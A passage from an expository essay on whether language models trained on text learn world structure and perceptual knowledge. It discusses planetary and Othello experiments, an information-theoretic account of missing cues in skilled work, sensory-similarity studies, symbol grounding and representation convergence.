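A model can predict very well without learning the structure a physicist would look for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity or something more like Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, which gives the path but not the force.

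Vafa and colleagues trained the model a little further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a model that already used Newton's law should learn this easily. It predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for a formula to fit its predictions, they got a different one for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, and did not depend on distance.

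Part of this test may have been unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a light planet follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the orbits may have held little information about the planets' masses, which the model needed. That would not explain why the resulting law of gravity left out distance.

Vafa and colleagues also took Othello models that could already predict moves and trained them to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors but still had exactly the same legal next moves as the real ones. Different positions can share the same legal moves, and the models tended to treat such positions alike. This makes sense because a network that can reread the whole transcript at every turn needs only as much of the board as the next move depends on.

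*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) also complicates the earlier success with probes. When training combined next-token prediction with a board probe, the probe always agreed with the true board, but the moves the model predicted as possible agreed with that board much less. Li and colleagues' alterations are better evidence than a probe's accuracy because they changed what the network did. But they tested only the choice of the next move, and a representation good enough for that may not carry over to other tasks.

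In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the planetary failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token. The tokens for neighbouring points therefore started out unrelated, and the model had to learn that the points were close together. It learnt this only roughly, and a model that cannot judge distances accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

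Liu and colleagues instead gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up when a model continues from its own predictions. They varied how many past positions the model could see. With 100 positions, the model's internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, it encoded the force almost exactly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

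A little physics explains the change. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly

2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

A model that is given only two positions in an orbit has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass, whereas one that is given a hundred can fit an ellipse and extend it. The longer history also gave better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points evens out the noise. So on this task, training to predict well favoured Kepler's ellipses over Newton's force law. The ellipses are valid structure that nobody had stated, but they don't help with questions about force.

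A model trained on a baker's log could make the same sort of substitution. It might use the time since mixing and the kitchen temperature to predict when the dough goes into the oven, without learning anything about how dough feels when it is ready. Its predictions would be good only as long as the baker used the same flour.

What the training text leaves out can also affect what a model learns. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built artificial worlds of 1,024 numbered places connected by moves. In one world, the move R always undid the move L, so if L led from place 1 to place 2, R led from 2 back to 1, even if the model had never seen that step. They trained models on 95% of the steps and tested them on the other 5%, all of which could be inferred from the training steps.

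Models that saw every intermediate place learnt the training steps but did no better than chance on steps missing from training. They could treat each step as a separate fact to look up. When Detkov and Thomson used the same routes but hid the intermediate places, the model had to work out where two moves together would lead, and accuracy averaged 96% across three kinds of rule.

Language models trained by ordinary next-token prediction on facts about renamed people showed a similar effect. After training on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models got about 1% of the missing facts right. After training on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", they got 73% right on questions about grandparents and 45% on relations that exactly reverse each other, such as predecessor and successor. The grandparent score probably overstates their ability, since "parent's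 parent" nearly gives the answer. In the artificial worlds, removing such shortcuts cut accuracy from 92% to 50%. Neither phrasing taught the models to infer "child" from "parent", where one parent can have several children.

People's writing often skips steps that the reader can fill in, so it may train a model to infer unstated things better than a log that records everything. But such a model could still miss a conclusion that follows strictly from what it has read, so it can fail to learn an unspoken rule even when the evidence for it is complete.

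### Whether this is tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies wanted a definition that required less than a program looking up a rule written into it, but more than a system giving answers that happen to fit a rule. If a network correctly sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, its answers may fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slit pupils mean cat", and we cannot tell from the answers alone which rule it uses, if either.

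For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when three conditions hold:

1. Its inputs and outputs mean something.
2. A single internal mechanism, which he calls a causal common factor, produces all the answers that the rule covers.
3. The inputs that the rule covers share some property that sets this mechanism going.

A network that had memorised a hundred sentences about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail the second condition, even if it answered every question correctly. Researchers can test for this by intervening on the network, because if the related answers share a mechanism, changing it should change them all together.

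Davies thought neural networks would fail the third condition, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. The word "coffee" produces different patterns of activity in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property for the mechanism to respond to. Budding replies that the patterns need only be close together. Modern language models place words with similar meanings near one another, and she argues that this is enough to send them through the same processing.

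Her main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 edited the weights of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new answer to differently worded questions and mostly kept its answers about other things. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or affected unrelated facts, and other researchers found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so it isn't clear that Meng and colleagues had found where the fact was stored.

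Othello-GPT arguably fits Davies's account better than the Eiffel Tower example does, because changing the network's internal representation of one disc changed its predictions for the moves that depended on that disc. Vafa and colleagues' planetary model seems to fail by the same standard. If its force predictions follow a different formula in each sample, it probably has no single mechanism for gravity.

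Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" differently. He was writing about a person who attends to a face or a patient while relying on clues he cannot fully describe. Davies's definition doesn't mention attention or perception, and it doesn't require that the knower be unable to state the rule. For example, the Eiffel Tower's location is written in thousands of texts and the model can state it, but on Budding's argument the model's knowledge of it can still be tacit, because nobody can read it off the weights without a great deal of interpretation. So even if Budding is right, a model could have a great deal of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense without any of the psychiatrist's skill, which is tacit in Polanyi's sense. Her argument does answer the objection that a system trained on words can only repeat them or follow rules that someone has put into words.

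### What a missing cue costs

In Othello, the list of moves fixes the position of every disc, so a good enough model can work out the whole board. Few records of skilled work are this complete. When a record omits a cue that the worker used, we can calculate how much worse the best possible predictor becomes.

Let A be the expert's decision, S the cue the expert perceived and C whatever context reached the record. A model that has to predict A from C has an expected loss of H(A|C), the uncertainty that remains about the decision once one knows the context, plus the cost of its own mistakes. That is the earlier formula averaged over contexts. Knowing the cue as well would reduce the uncertainty to H(A|S,C). The difference between the two is called the conditional mutual information, I(A;S|C), and it measures how much the cue would have added to what the context already gives. So

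expected loss = H(A|S,C) + I(A;S|C) + the model's own error.

The first term is the expert's inconsistency, the part of the decision that even someone who knew the cue could not predict. The second is how much harder the decision is to predict without the cue. The third is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and the true frequencies. A larger model or more records of the same kind can reduce only the third term, since the first two don't depend on the model.

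Take a baker who presses each batch of dough to decide whether it is ready for the oven. Suppose that half the batches are ready, and that the baker judges both kinds correctly 95% of the time. To keep things simple, let the cue S be the dough's true state, ready or not. The baker's decisions are then slightly unpredictable even to someone who knows S:

H(A|S) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

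If the log records only the decisions, with no clue to the state of each batch, the best predictor assigns 50% to each option every time. It is right half the time, and its loss is 1 bit per decision. The baker's lapses account for 0.29 bits of that loss, and the other 0.71 bits come from lacking the information the baker got by feeling the dough.

Now suppose that an assistant also writes a note about each batch, perhaps on how far it has risen. The note is right about the dough's state 80% of the time, and its errors have nothing to do with the baker's. The note and the baker agree when both are right or both are wrong:

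0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.77.

The best predictor follows the note and is right 77% of the time. Its loss is −0.77 log₂ 0.77 − 0.23 log₂ 0.23 ≈ 0.78 bits. The baker's loss is 0.29 bits, so the missing cue accounts for the difference of 0.49 bits.

| What the record holds about each batch | Best predictor is right | Lowest loss (bits) | Due to the missing cue (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
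| A note that is right 80% of the time | 77% | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| The dough's state | 95% | 0.29 | 0 |

The predictor in the first row has perfect probability calibration but no perceptual calibration, like the student who answers "30%" for every patient. Good probability calibration is therefore not evidence that a model can do the baker's job.

The example also shows that this limit is different from the one deadneurons argues for, which is that perceptual skill involves too many variables for language to carry. The missing cue here is a single yes or no that the assistant could have written down in one word, and the predictor does badly only because nobody did. Conversely, leaving out a cue with fifty interacting variables would not make the predictions worse if the rest of the record happened to determine it.

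### Many texts and one batch of dough

Enough text can make up for the missing cue in some cases, but not all. Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on the results of individual coin flips and then asked about the coin. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so no single document could have settled the question. The models were not very accurate when asked directly, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave a higher probability to "80%". From those probabilities, the researchers correctly identified the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

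A coin's bias stays the same from flip to flip, so every flip adds a little evidence about it. But knowing the bias doesn't determine the next flip. A model that has learnt that the coin lands heads 70% of the time will be right on about 70% of flips if it always guesses heads. If it instead gives heads a 70% probability each time, its loss will average 0.88 bits per flip, however many more flips it sees.

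The same goes for the bakery. A model can estimate how often the baker finds the dough ready to within about 5 percentage points (one standard error) from 100 logged decisions, and to within half a point from 10,000. In both cases, it forecasts about a 50% chance that the baker will find tomorrow's batch ready.

Pooling can recover constants other than averages, such as the position of City 50337, the rules of Othello and the regularities that Luo and colleagues' model found in neuroscience papers. Which colours people find similar, or which notes sound close in pitch, may also be constant enough for text to reveal. Part of an expert's skill is constant in the same way. If many bakers mention in passing how the dough sprang back and what they did next, a model might work out how much weight they give to springiness, even though none of them stated it. The model could learn this rule and still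 be unable to judge tomorrow's batch, because it would need to know how that dough springs back.

More evidence about the same batch would improve the prediction. If three assistants each write a note that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about the dough 89.6% of the time, and the best predictor's accuracy on the baker's decision rises from 77% to about 86%. The model could learn how far to trust each assistant from thousands of notes about other batches, but even then, with a single note about tomorrow's dough, its accuracy would be no higher than 77%.

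## How much of what people perceive can be recovered from text alone?

Orange looks more like red than like blue. Unlike the state of a particular batch of dough, this relation is stable and the same for nearly everyone, so a model might recover it by pooling text. Psychologists have measured many such relations by asking people how alike two colours or two notes seem. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and compare its answers with people's.

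### Similarity from symbols

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The models received each stimulus as a symbol, such as a hex code (the six-character code for a colour on a web page) for a colour, a frequency in hertz for a note, or just a name for a flavour or instrument.

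Marjieh and colleagues asked the model to rate how similar two stimuli were on a scale from 0 to 1. Each prompt contained three example pairs with people's ratings, followed by a new pair to rate. The three examples stayed the same throughout, so the model was shown very few of the human ratings. The researchers averaged ten of the model's ratings for each pair, then calculated the correlation, r, between these averages and people's average ratings. An r of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together in a perfect linear relation, and an r of 0 means that they have no linear relation.

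| Stimuli | Given to the model as | Best model | r with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 musical notes | Hertz | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| 14 colours | Hex codes | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| 8 tones of different loudness | Decibels | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| 16 consonants | Phonetic symbols | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| 10 flavours | Names | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| 12 instruments (timbre) | Names | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

A low correlation can come from noise in the human ratings as well as from the model's errors. Marjieh and colleagues had collected the ratings of notes and consonants themselves, so they could split the raters in half and measure how well the halves agreed. The correlation between halves was 0.90 for notes and 0.46 for consonants. GPT-4 agreed with people about consonants roughly as well as people agreed with each other. There is no such figure for taste or timbre, where the human data may also be noisy.

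Multidimensional scaling turns similarity ratings into a map, with stimuli rated more alike placed closer together. GPT-4's ratings of colours produced the colour wheel. Wavelength runs in a straight line from violet to red, but people see the two ends as somewhat alike, which bends the line into a circle.

The notes produced a spiral. Notes sound less alike the further apart they are, except that Western listeners hear a strong likeness between notes an octave (12 semitones) apart, where one frequency is double the other. A spiral can represent both facts. Put the note p semitones up the scale at the point

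(cos(2πp/12), sin(2πp/12), hp),

where h is how far the spiral climbs per semitone. Two notes d semitones apart are then separated by a distance of

√(2 − 2cos(2πd/12) + h²d²).

With h = 0.1, notes six semitones apart lie on opposite sides of the spiral, 2.09 units from each other, while notes an octave (12 semitones) apart are only 1.2 units from each other. The models' similarity ratings jumped at exactly an octave, as people's did.

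### What the symbols give away

The colour wheel and the pitch spiral are in textbooks. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings of notes, its answers mentioned octaves and frequency ratios. The human ratings were new, so GPT-4 can't have memorised them, but it could have produced its own by combining a well-known rule about octaves with some arithmetic. If so, its ratings don't show that text reveals perceptual facts nobody has stated.

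Predicting the loudness ratings takes even less knowledge. The eight tones ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels. In the prompt's three examples, identical tones had a rating of 1, tones 1 decibel apart had a rating of about 0.51, and tones 1.5 decibels apart had a rating of about 0.35. A model that subtracted one decibel level from the other and continued the curve from these examples would do well without any concept of loudness.

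Hex codes also help because they specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should mix. Engineers chose those three colours to suit the human eye, so the code already contains some of the structure of colour vision. The three kinds of stimulus that came with numerical values had the three highest correlations, although they also differed from the others in other ways.

Another complication with GPT-4's result for colour is that OpenAI trained it on images as well as text. Marjieh and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the average of the two older models, which were trained on text alone. GPT-4 did better by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste. They attribute the gains to richer training text, because images should have helped most with colour. Subtracting 0.15 from GPT-4's colour result gives a text-only average of about 0.74, which is a safer estimate of what text supplied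 to models of that period.

Marjieh and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to name 330 colours from a list of 15 names, in English and in Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue and light blue, and GPT-4 used both when prompted in Russian, much as Russian speakers do. But it usually called 46 of the colours "turquoise", while people usually used that name for only 15. The model could relate turquoise to blue and green and still apply the name to too many colours. Knowing where a category ends is closer to what a baker needs, since the baker has to judge when dough is springy enough.

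### Which senses a word brings to mind

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested a much wider range of concepts. The researchers asked four models from 2023 and early 2024 to rate about 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two large surveys. Some questions were about general qualities, such as how exciting a word is. Others were about the senses or the body, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso. The models at first replied that they had no body, so the researchers had to ask about "human beings" instead.

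People disagree about such things, so for each model and each question, Xu and colleagues compared how well the model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with each other. They then counted the comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less with people than people did with each other.

| Questions about | Comparisons | No evidence of lower agreement |
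|---|---|---|
| General qualities | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 had all six successes on the senses and movement. The two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, had none in 22 attempts. Gemini also had none, although Google had trained it on images.

Finding no evidence that a model falls short of people is weaker than finding that it matches them. But the difference in sample size is unlikely to explain why the models scored worse on questions about the senses than on general ones. Xu and colleagues had 22,730 pairs of people for each general question and only 105 for each question about the senses. A real shortfall is easier to miss with fewer pairs, so the smaller sample should have made the models look better on the senses.

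They also found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most where the question was closely tied to vision, which suggests that images helped. This conflicts with Marjieh and colleagues' reading of GPT-4's results. But Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4.

Newer models do much better on the senses. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, how strongly they related 751 nouns to each of 14 dimensions, such as colour, sound, emotion and time. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings across all the dimensions. The paper estimates the highest achievable correlation at about 0.89 in the main text but 0.78 in an appendix. If the appendix is right, the best models have almost reached that limit.

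On the sensory dimensions alone, the six models with the best overall scores had correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Size made a large difference. Google's Gemma 3 scored −0.09 with 4 billion parameters and 0.70 with 27 billion. Images don't seem to have been necessary, since the text-only Qwen3 8B scored 0.81, while Qwen3-VL 8B, the version that also takes images, scored 0.30.

Models remain weak on movement. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.88 on the senses and 0.12 on movement, and larger models were not reliably better. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement, or that learning about it may depend more on having a body.

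These scores partly measure how familiar a model is with the test. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of some English words and tested it on others. The match between its pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English score to 0.58. The extra training contained no ratings of the test words, so the model must have drawn on what it had already learnt about them. The extra training probably mainly taught it how people use the scale. Training on sensory questions in a different format helped much less.

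Even a perfect score would be only modest evidence about perception. The questions are about how much people use smell to experience a rose, not what a rose smells like, so someone born without a sense of smell could answer them all correctly.

### What models mention without being asked

Naming the dimension in the question cues a model to consider it. Chlapanis and colleagues also ran a freer test, giving the models 293 abstract nouns and asking for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They sorted the answers into sensory and bodily experience, emotion and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations, then checked whether the mix of categories varied from word to word as it did in people's answers.

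No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, and the estimated ceiling was 0.97. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, scored highest, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 0.26. The leading models gave about as many sensory answers as people overall, but for different words. They also relied more on verbal associations and mentioned emotions and inner states less often than people did.

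Chlapanis and colleagues regard this as a natural result of learning to predict words from other words, and doubt that more text will fix it. Their experiment can't establish the cause, though, because the chat models they tested had further training after next-token prediction, which may have changed what the models list.

"Justice" has no colour or smell, so an odd list of associations for it is not a perceptual mistake. Tests with abstract words can show which knowledge a model uses when nobody directs it, which is somewhat relevant to a skill that partly consists of noticing things unprompted. They can't show whether the model would recognise anything it was shown. The models' lists also differed from people's for things that one can see and touch. In a second experiment, which also included 119 concrete words, the best correlation between models and people for those words was 0.53, whereas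 different groups of people would correlate with each other at above 0.9.

### Colour without sight

People who are blind from birth also have to learn about colour from language, so what they know about it gives some idea of how much language can convey about a missing sense. Unlike text-only models, though, they can touch and hear.

The psychologists Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues have studied what blind people know about appearance. Marjieh and colleagues cite their work as evidence that people can gain a rich understanding of colour through language. But Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* that the blind participants in a 2019 study by Kim, Elli and Bedny had much more difficulty than sighted people in grouping and sorting animals by colour. Blind people can learn something about shape, texture and size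 from descriptions and inference.

These findings are compatible because general knowledge of colour differs from knowledge of particular colours. Someone can learn from conversation that orange is close to red, or that repainting a car doesn't make it a different kind of car, and reason from there. But they can't work out an animal's colour this way and have to be told it. Sighted people have little reason to mention a colour that everyone around them can see, so language may be least informative about what is most visually obvious.

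A model may still learn facts that a blind person never hears, because it is trained on so much more text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training text would take a person 20,000 years to read, so even a rarely mentioned colour might appear many times. An expert's cue is harder to learn from text if only a few hundred people have noticed it and none of them writes about it.

### Questions about the senses

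Yang and colleagues also tested whether models distinguish sensory opposites. They took 349 sets of three words, such as "dry", "waterless" and "wet", and put each word into ordinary sentences. A model represents a word as a vector, a long list of numbers. It got a set right if its vector for "dry" was closer to the one for "waterless" than to the one for "wet", so guessing would score 50%.

BERT, a text-only model from 2018, scored highest of all the models, at 72.2%. Training on images gave no clear advantage overall, although CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with captions, did best on visual words, at 75.4%. Many of the errors are understandable. "Wet" and "dry" occur in similar sentences, about towels and weather, while "waterless" is rare, so a model that learns from context may place the opposites close together. The test may also be unfair to next-token predictors, because Yang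 and colleagues used their last layer, which mainly serves to predict the next word.

The same study included 1,400 multiple-choice questions, whose results depend less on how a model arranges its vectors. The questions on sound, touch, taste and smell asked, for example, which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. People answered 88% of these correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 92%. Claude had helped to draft the questions, which might have favoured it, but GPT-4o also scored 91%, and the text-only Llama 3.1 405B scored 86%.

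The models did much worse on the visual questions, where the best model scored 61% and people scored 85%. They had most trouble imagining a shape or a body in a new position. One question was which way the opening in the lower half of a "3" faces after a horizontal cut. The answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose up. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The results still suggest that "visual knowledge" is too broad a category, because knowing that pineapples are rough only requires a fact, while answering the question about the "3" requires manipulating a mental image.

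Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, make a stronger case for text. They gave the text-only model LLaMA3-70B written definitions of everyday objects and recorded its internal activity just before it named each one. They used that activity to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out when shown pictures, which the model never saw. The predictions were right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 43% for an older set of word vectors. But people could choose for any reason. Someone who picks a hammer as the odd one out from a set with two animals may be thinking about what the objects are, so the result doesn't isolate what text conveys about how they look.

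### Predicting a judgement and making one

In these experiments, the models never had to tell two real stimuli apart. The loudness test makes the difference especially clear, because its human data came from people's mistakes. If pₓᵧ is how often people take tone x for tone y, and pₓₓ how often they identify x correctly, then the similarity of the two tones is

√(pₓᵧ pᵧₓ / (pₓₓ pᵧᵧ)).

Suppose people identify each of two tones correctly 80% of the time and otherwise mistake it for the other. The tones' similarity is then 0.25, and it rises to 0.67 if people are right only 60% of the time. A model that predicts these similarities predicts which tones people find hard to distinguish. Even if its predictions were perfect, it could be no help in identifying a tone someone had just heard.

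The models also received stimuli that somebody had already identified. A hex code specifies the colour exactly, and the word "oboe" names the instrument. Perceptual calibration mostly consists of making that identification. The hard part of chick sexing is deciding whether the bead is round or flat, and a model that is given the word "round" doesn't have to make that decision.

The human judgements were also mostly averages over ordinary people. Two chick vents that look identical to almost everyone look quite different to a professional chick sexer, so the average similarity rating would reflect how they look to novices. A high correlation with such ratings shows that a model has learned relations that most people perceive, among things that have names or codes. It is weak evidence about expert skill, which involves perceiving what most people miss.

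Zhong, Gatti and colleagues (2026), in *TouchAI*, came closer to real stimuli. In early 2024 they asked 40 people to feel two pieces of cloth hidden in a black box and describe how one (the target) differed from the other (the reference). An AI system was given the identity of the reference and had to pick out the target from 20 textiles. It used an OpenAI model to turn the person's words and a written description of each textile into vectors. To guess, it added the vector for the person's words to the vector for the reference and chose the textile whose vector was closest in direction to the sum. After a wrong guess, the person compared the target with the cloth the system had guessed, and the system tried again, up to five times.

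The system found the target in 18 of 80 tasks, or 22.5%. Five random guesses among the 19 textiles other than the reference would succeed

1 − (18/19)⁵ ≈ 23.7%

of the time. It identified silk satin every time, but silk satin was the target only four times, and a system that simply tended to guess it would have done just as well.

Participants' ratings suggest a different explanation for this failure than deadneurons's view that language is too narrow for perceptual skill. Participants rated how well each guess matched their description and how similar the guessed cloth felt to the target. If the words leave out what matters, guesses should often match the description well but feel wrong, yet this happened in only 4.9% of cases. In 34.4%, the guess did badly on both ratings, so the system often failed to use the words it had. The same person gave both ratings, one after the other, and may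 not have kept them fully separate.

Adding vectors may partly explain the wrong guesses. If "rough" and "smooth" have similar vectors, as Yang and colleagues' results suggest they might, then adding the vector for "less rough than this one" could move the guess towards rough cloth. A model that could reason about the descriptions might do better. Zhong and colleagues did not ask another person to guess from the same descriptions, so their results don't show whether the words contained enough information to identify the cloth.

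## Does knowing how a thing is described let a model recognise it?

A language model that has read Biederman and Shiffrar's instruction sheet can describe the bead correctly, but people who read the sheet could also recognise the bead in a photograph.

To sort chicks, a model would need a photograph or other input from each chick, and a link between the word "round" and the patterns of light and dark that a round bead makes. It is unclear whether text can supply that link. A good test would be to give the model the description and see whether it sorts new pictures correctly after few or no labelled examples. The novices who read the sheet came close to passing such a test.

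### Words that lead only to other words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything, a question he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to learning Chinese, as a first language, from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads to more words, and the learner never reaches one they understand. Harnad concluded that some symbols have to connect directly to sensory input.

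But not all of them do. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight from the description "a horse with stripes". The chick sheet worked in the same way, because its readers could already see that a thing was round, but a text-only model has no such visual skill to build on.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict what each person will say next. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful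 answer.

The bear is no longer a good example, because a language model has read a great deal about bears and sticks and can put together sensible advice, while the octopus had only two people's messages to learn from. But Bender and Koller also claimed that, however well the octopus used a word, it could not pick out the thing the word refers to from a row of objects, and more reading doesn't obviously help with that.

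### Fluent people who lack the ability

The sociologist Harry Collins uses the term interactional expertise for fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to practise it. He acquired it by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves.

In 2006 Collins and his colleagues tested the idea with imitation games. A judge typed questions to two hidden people, one who had a certain ability and one who pretended to have it, and tried to tell which was which. Judges with normal colour vision did no better than guessing when colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, but judges usually caught people without perfect pitch who pretended to have it.

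Collins attributes the difference to immersion. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour, whereas few people hear much talk about perfect pitch. A text-only model has also been trained on a great deal of talk about colour, so it is no surprise that it can discuss colour convincingly. But a colour-blind player who fooled every judge would still confuse reds and greens.

The comparison is inexact because most colour-blind people see some colours and can match many colour words to things. Their fluency may therefore come partly from sight.

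### Letters that a model cannot see

Lee and Lim (2024), in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, looked for a similar gap in language models. One model correctly described the letter H as two vertical lines joined by a horizontal line, but then answered that the letter's top half does not mirror its bottom half.

The H-Test consists of ten sorting tasks that depend on how words look or sound. In one, only the items in group A end with a punctuation mark. In others, the group A items rhyme or read the same backwards. The prompt contains up to 50 sorted examples but not the rule.

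People who saw the same kind of examples sorted everything correctly. Six language-only models averaged between 44.8% and 60.4%, where guessing would score 50%. Extra examples made little difference, and reasoning step by step generally lowered the scores. Training GPT-3.5 on another 1,000 examples of each task did not significantly improve its scores. Two multimodal models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, did much better, scoring 75.0% and 76.2%.

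Lee and Lim could not establish whether sight caused those higher scores. They also compared a language model with a version that could take images. The score rose from 30.7% to 54.9%, which is still close to guessing, and they thought better instruction-following explained the gain.

One less interesting explanation for many of the failures is that software splits text into tokens before a language model receives it. A word like "adventurously" arrives as a few arbitrary numbers that don't show it ends in "ly". Most of the tasks need only spelling, which a blind person could learn. Lee and Lim avoided stating the rules because a model could then reason from memorised facts, such as that "elephant" starts with E and that E is a vowel. So the test may measure whether models detect a feature unprompted more than whether they need sight. It also covers models from 2024 and earlier, and later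 ones may do much better.

### What Mary could recognise

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that a system that had never sensed anything could still think. It could do arithmetic and logic, and speculate about the causes of its own thoughts. But it could only partly grasp concepts such as "red" and "loud", by relying on how other people use the words or on the concepts' mathematical structure. It also could not fully understand how to ride a bicycle, one of Polanyi's examples.

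Chalmers nevertheless thinks that text-only models and multimodal ones differ less than they seem. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without images on law exams and similar tests, and the scores were usually equal or very close. Chalmers also cites evidence that text-only models arrange colours and directions in nearly the same way as multimodal models do. An image file is a string of numbers, so one could write it out as text. He expects that a powerful text-only model given all of a multimodal model's images in this form would perform about as well on questions asked in words.

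This is plausible, but it doesn't show that descriptions are enough for recognition, because the exams asked questions in words. A model trained on millions of images written out as text has received recordings of the cue itself, so it is barely text-only.

Chalmers also discusses the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. He suggests that if Mary were an ideal reasoner, leaving the room might not let her answer any question she couldn't answer before.

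Suppose, though, that Mary walks out and finds two unlabelled cards, one red and one green. She can see that they differ, but what she has read about how different red and green look doesn't tell her which is which. She would do better with cards of every colour. She already knows light from dark, so she could look for yellow, the lightest of the strong colours, and then work out the others from what she has read about which colours look alike.

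### Two maps of the same world

A model might be able to do what Mary does with the full set of cards. Its vectors for words or pictures form a kind of map on which similar things lie close together. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the maps of different models become more alike as the models grow, even when one model learns from images and another from text. They propose that the maps are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

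Huh and colleagues measured agreement between a vision model and a language model using 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten nearest pictures on the vision model's map and the ten captions nearest to its own caption on the language model's map. They then counted how many pictures on the first list had their captions on the second.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Back into Plato's Cave* and found that the lists shared 13.5% of their items. When they gave the models 15 million items to choose neighbours from, the overlap fell to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared between 35% and 62% in similarly enlarged collections. In a small collection, two models may pick the same neighbour for a car simply because there are few cars. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while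 the language model picks a caption about the same make of car.

More detailed captions narrowed the gap only up to about 100 to 250 words. Beyond that, agreement between vision and language models about which pictures are more alike stayed at 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. However, the figure rose to 77–85% when they compared only pictures of the same kind of thing.

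Similarity scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, whose weights are random, scored 0.864 on a common similarity measure, while trained ones scored 0.612. Some of the agreement between language models must therefore come from their design.

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) found in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* that prompting matters too. They gave captions to Qwen3-32B, a text-only model, asked it to imagine seeing or hearing what the captions described, and recorded its internal activity as it wrote another 128 tokens. Asking it to imagine seeing made its internal representations more similar to a vision model's, and asking it to imagine hearing made them more similar to an audio model's.

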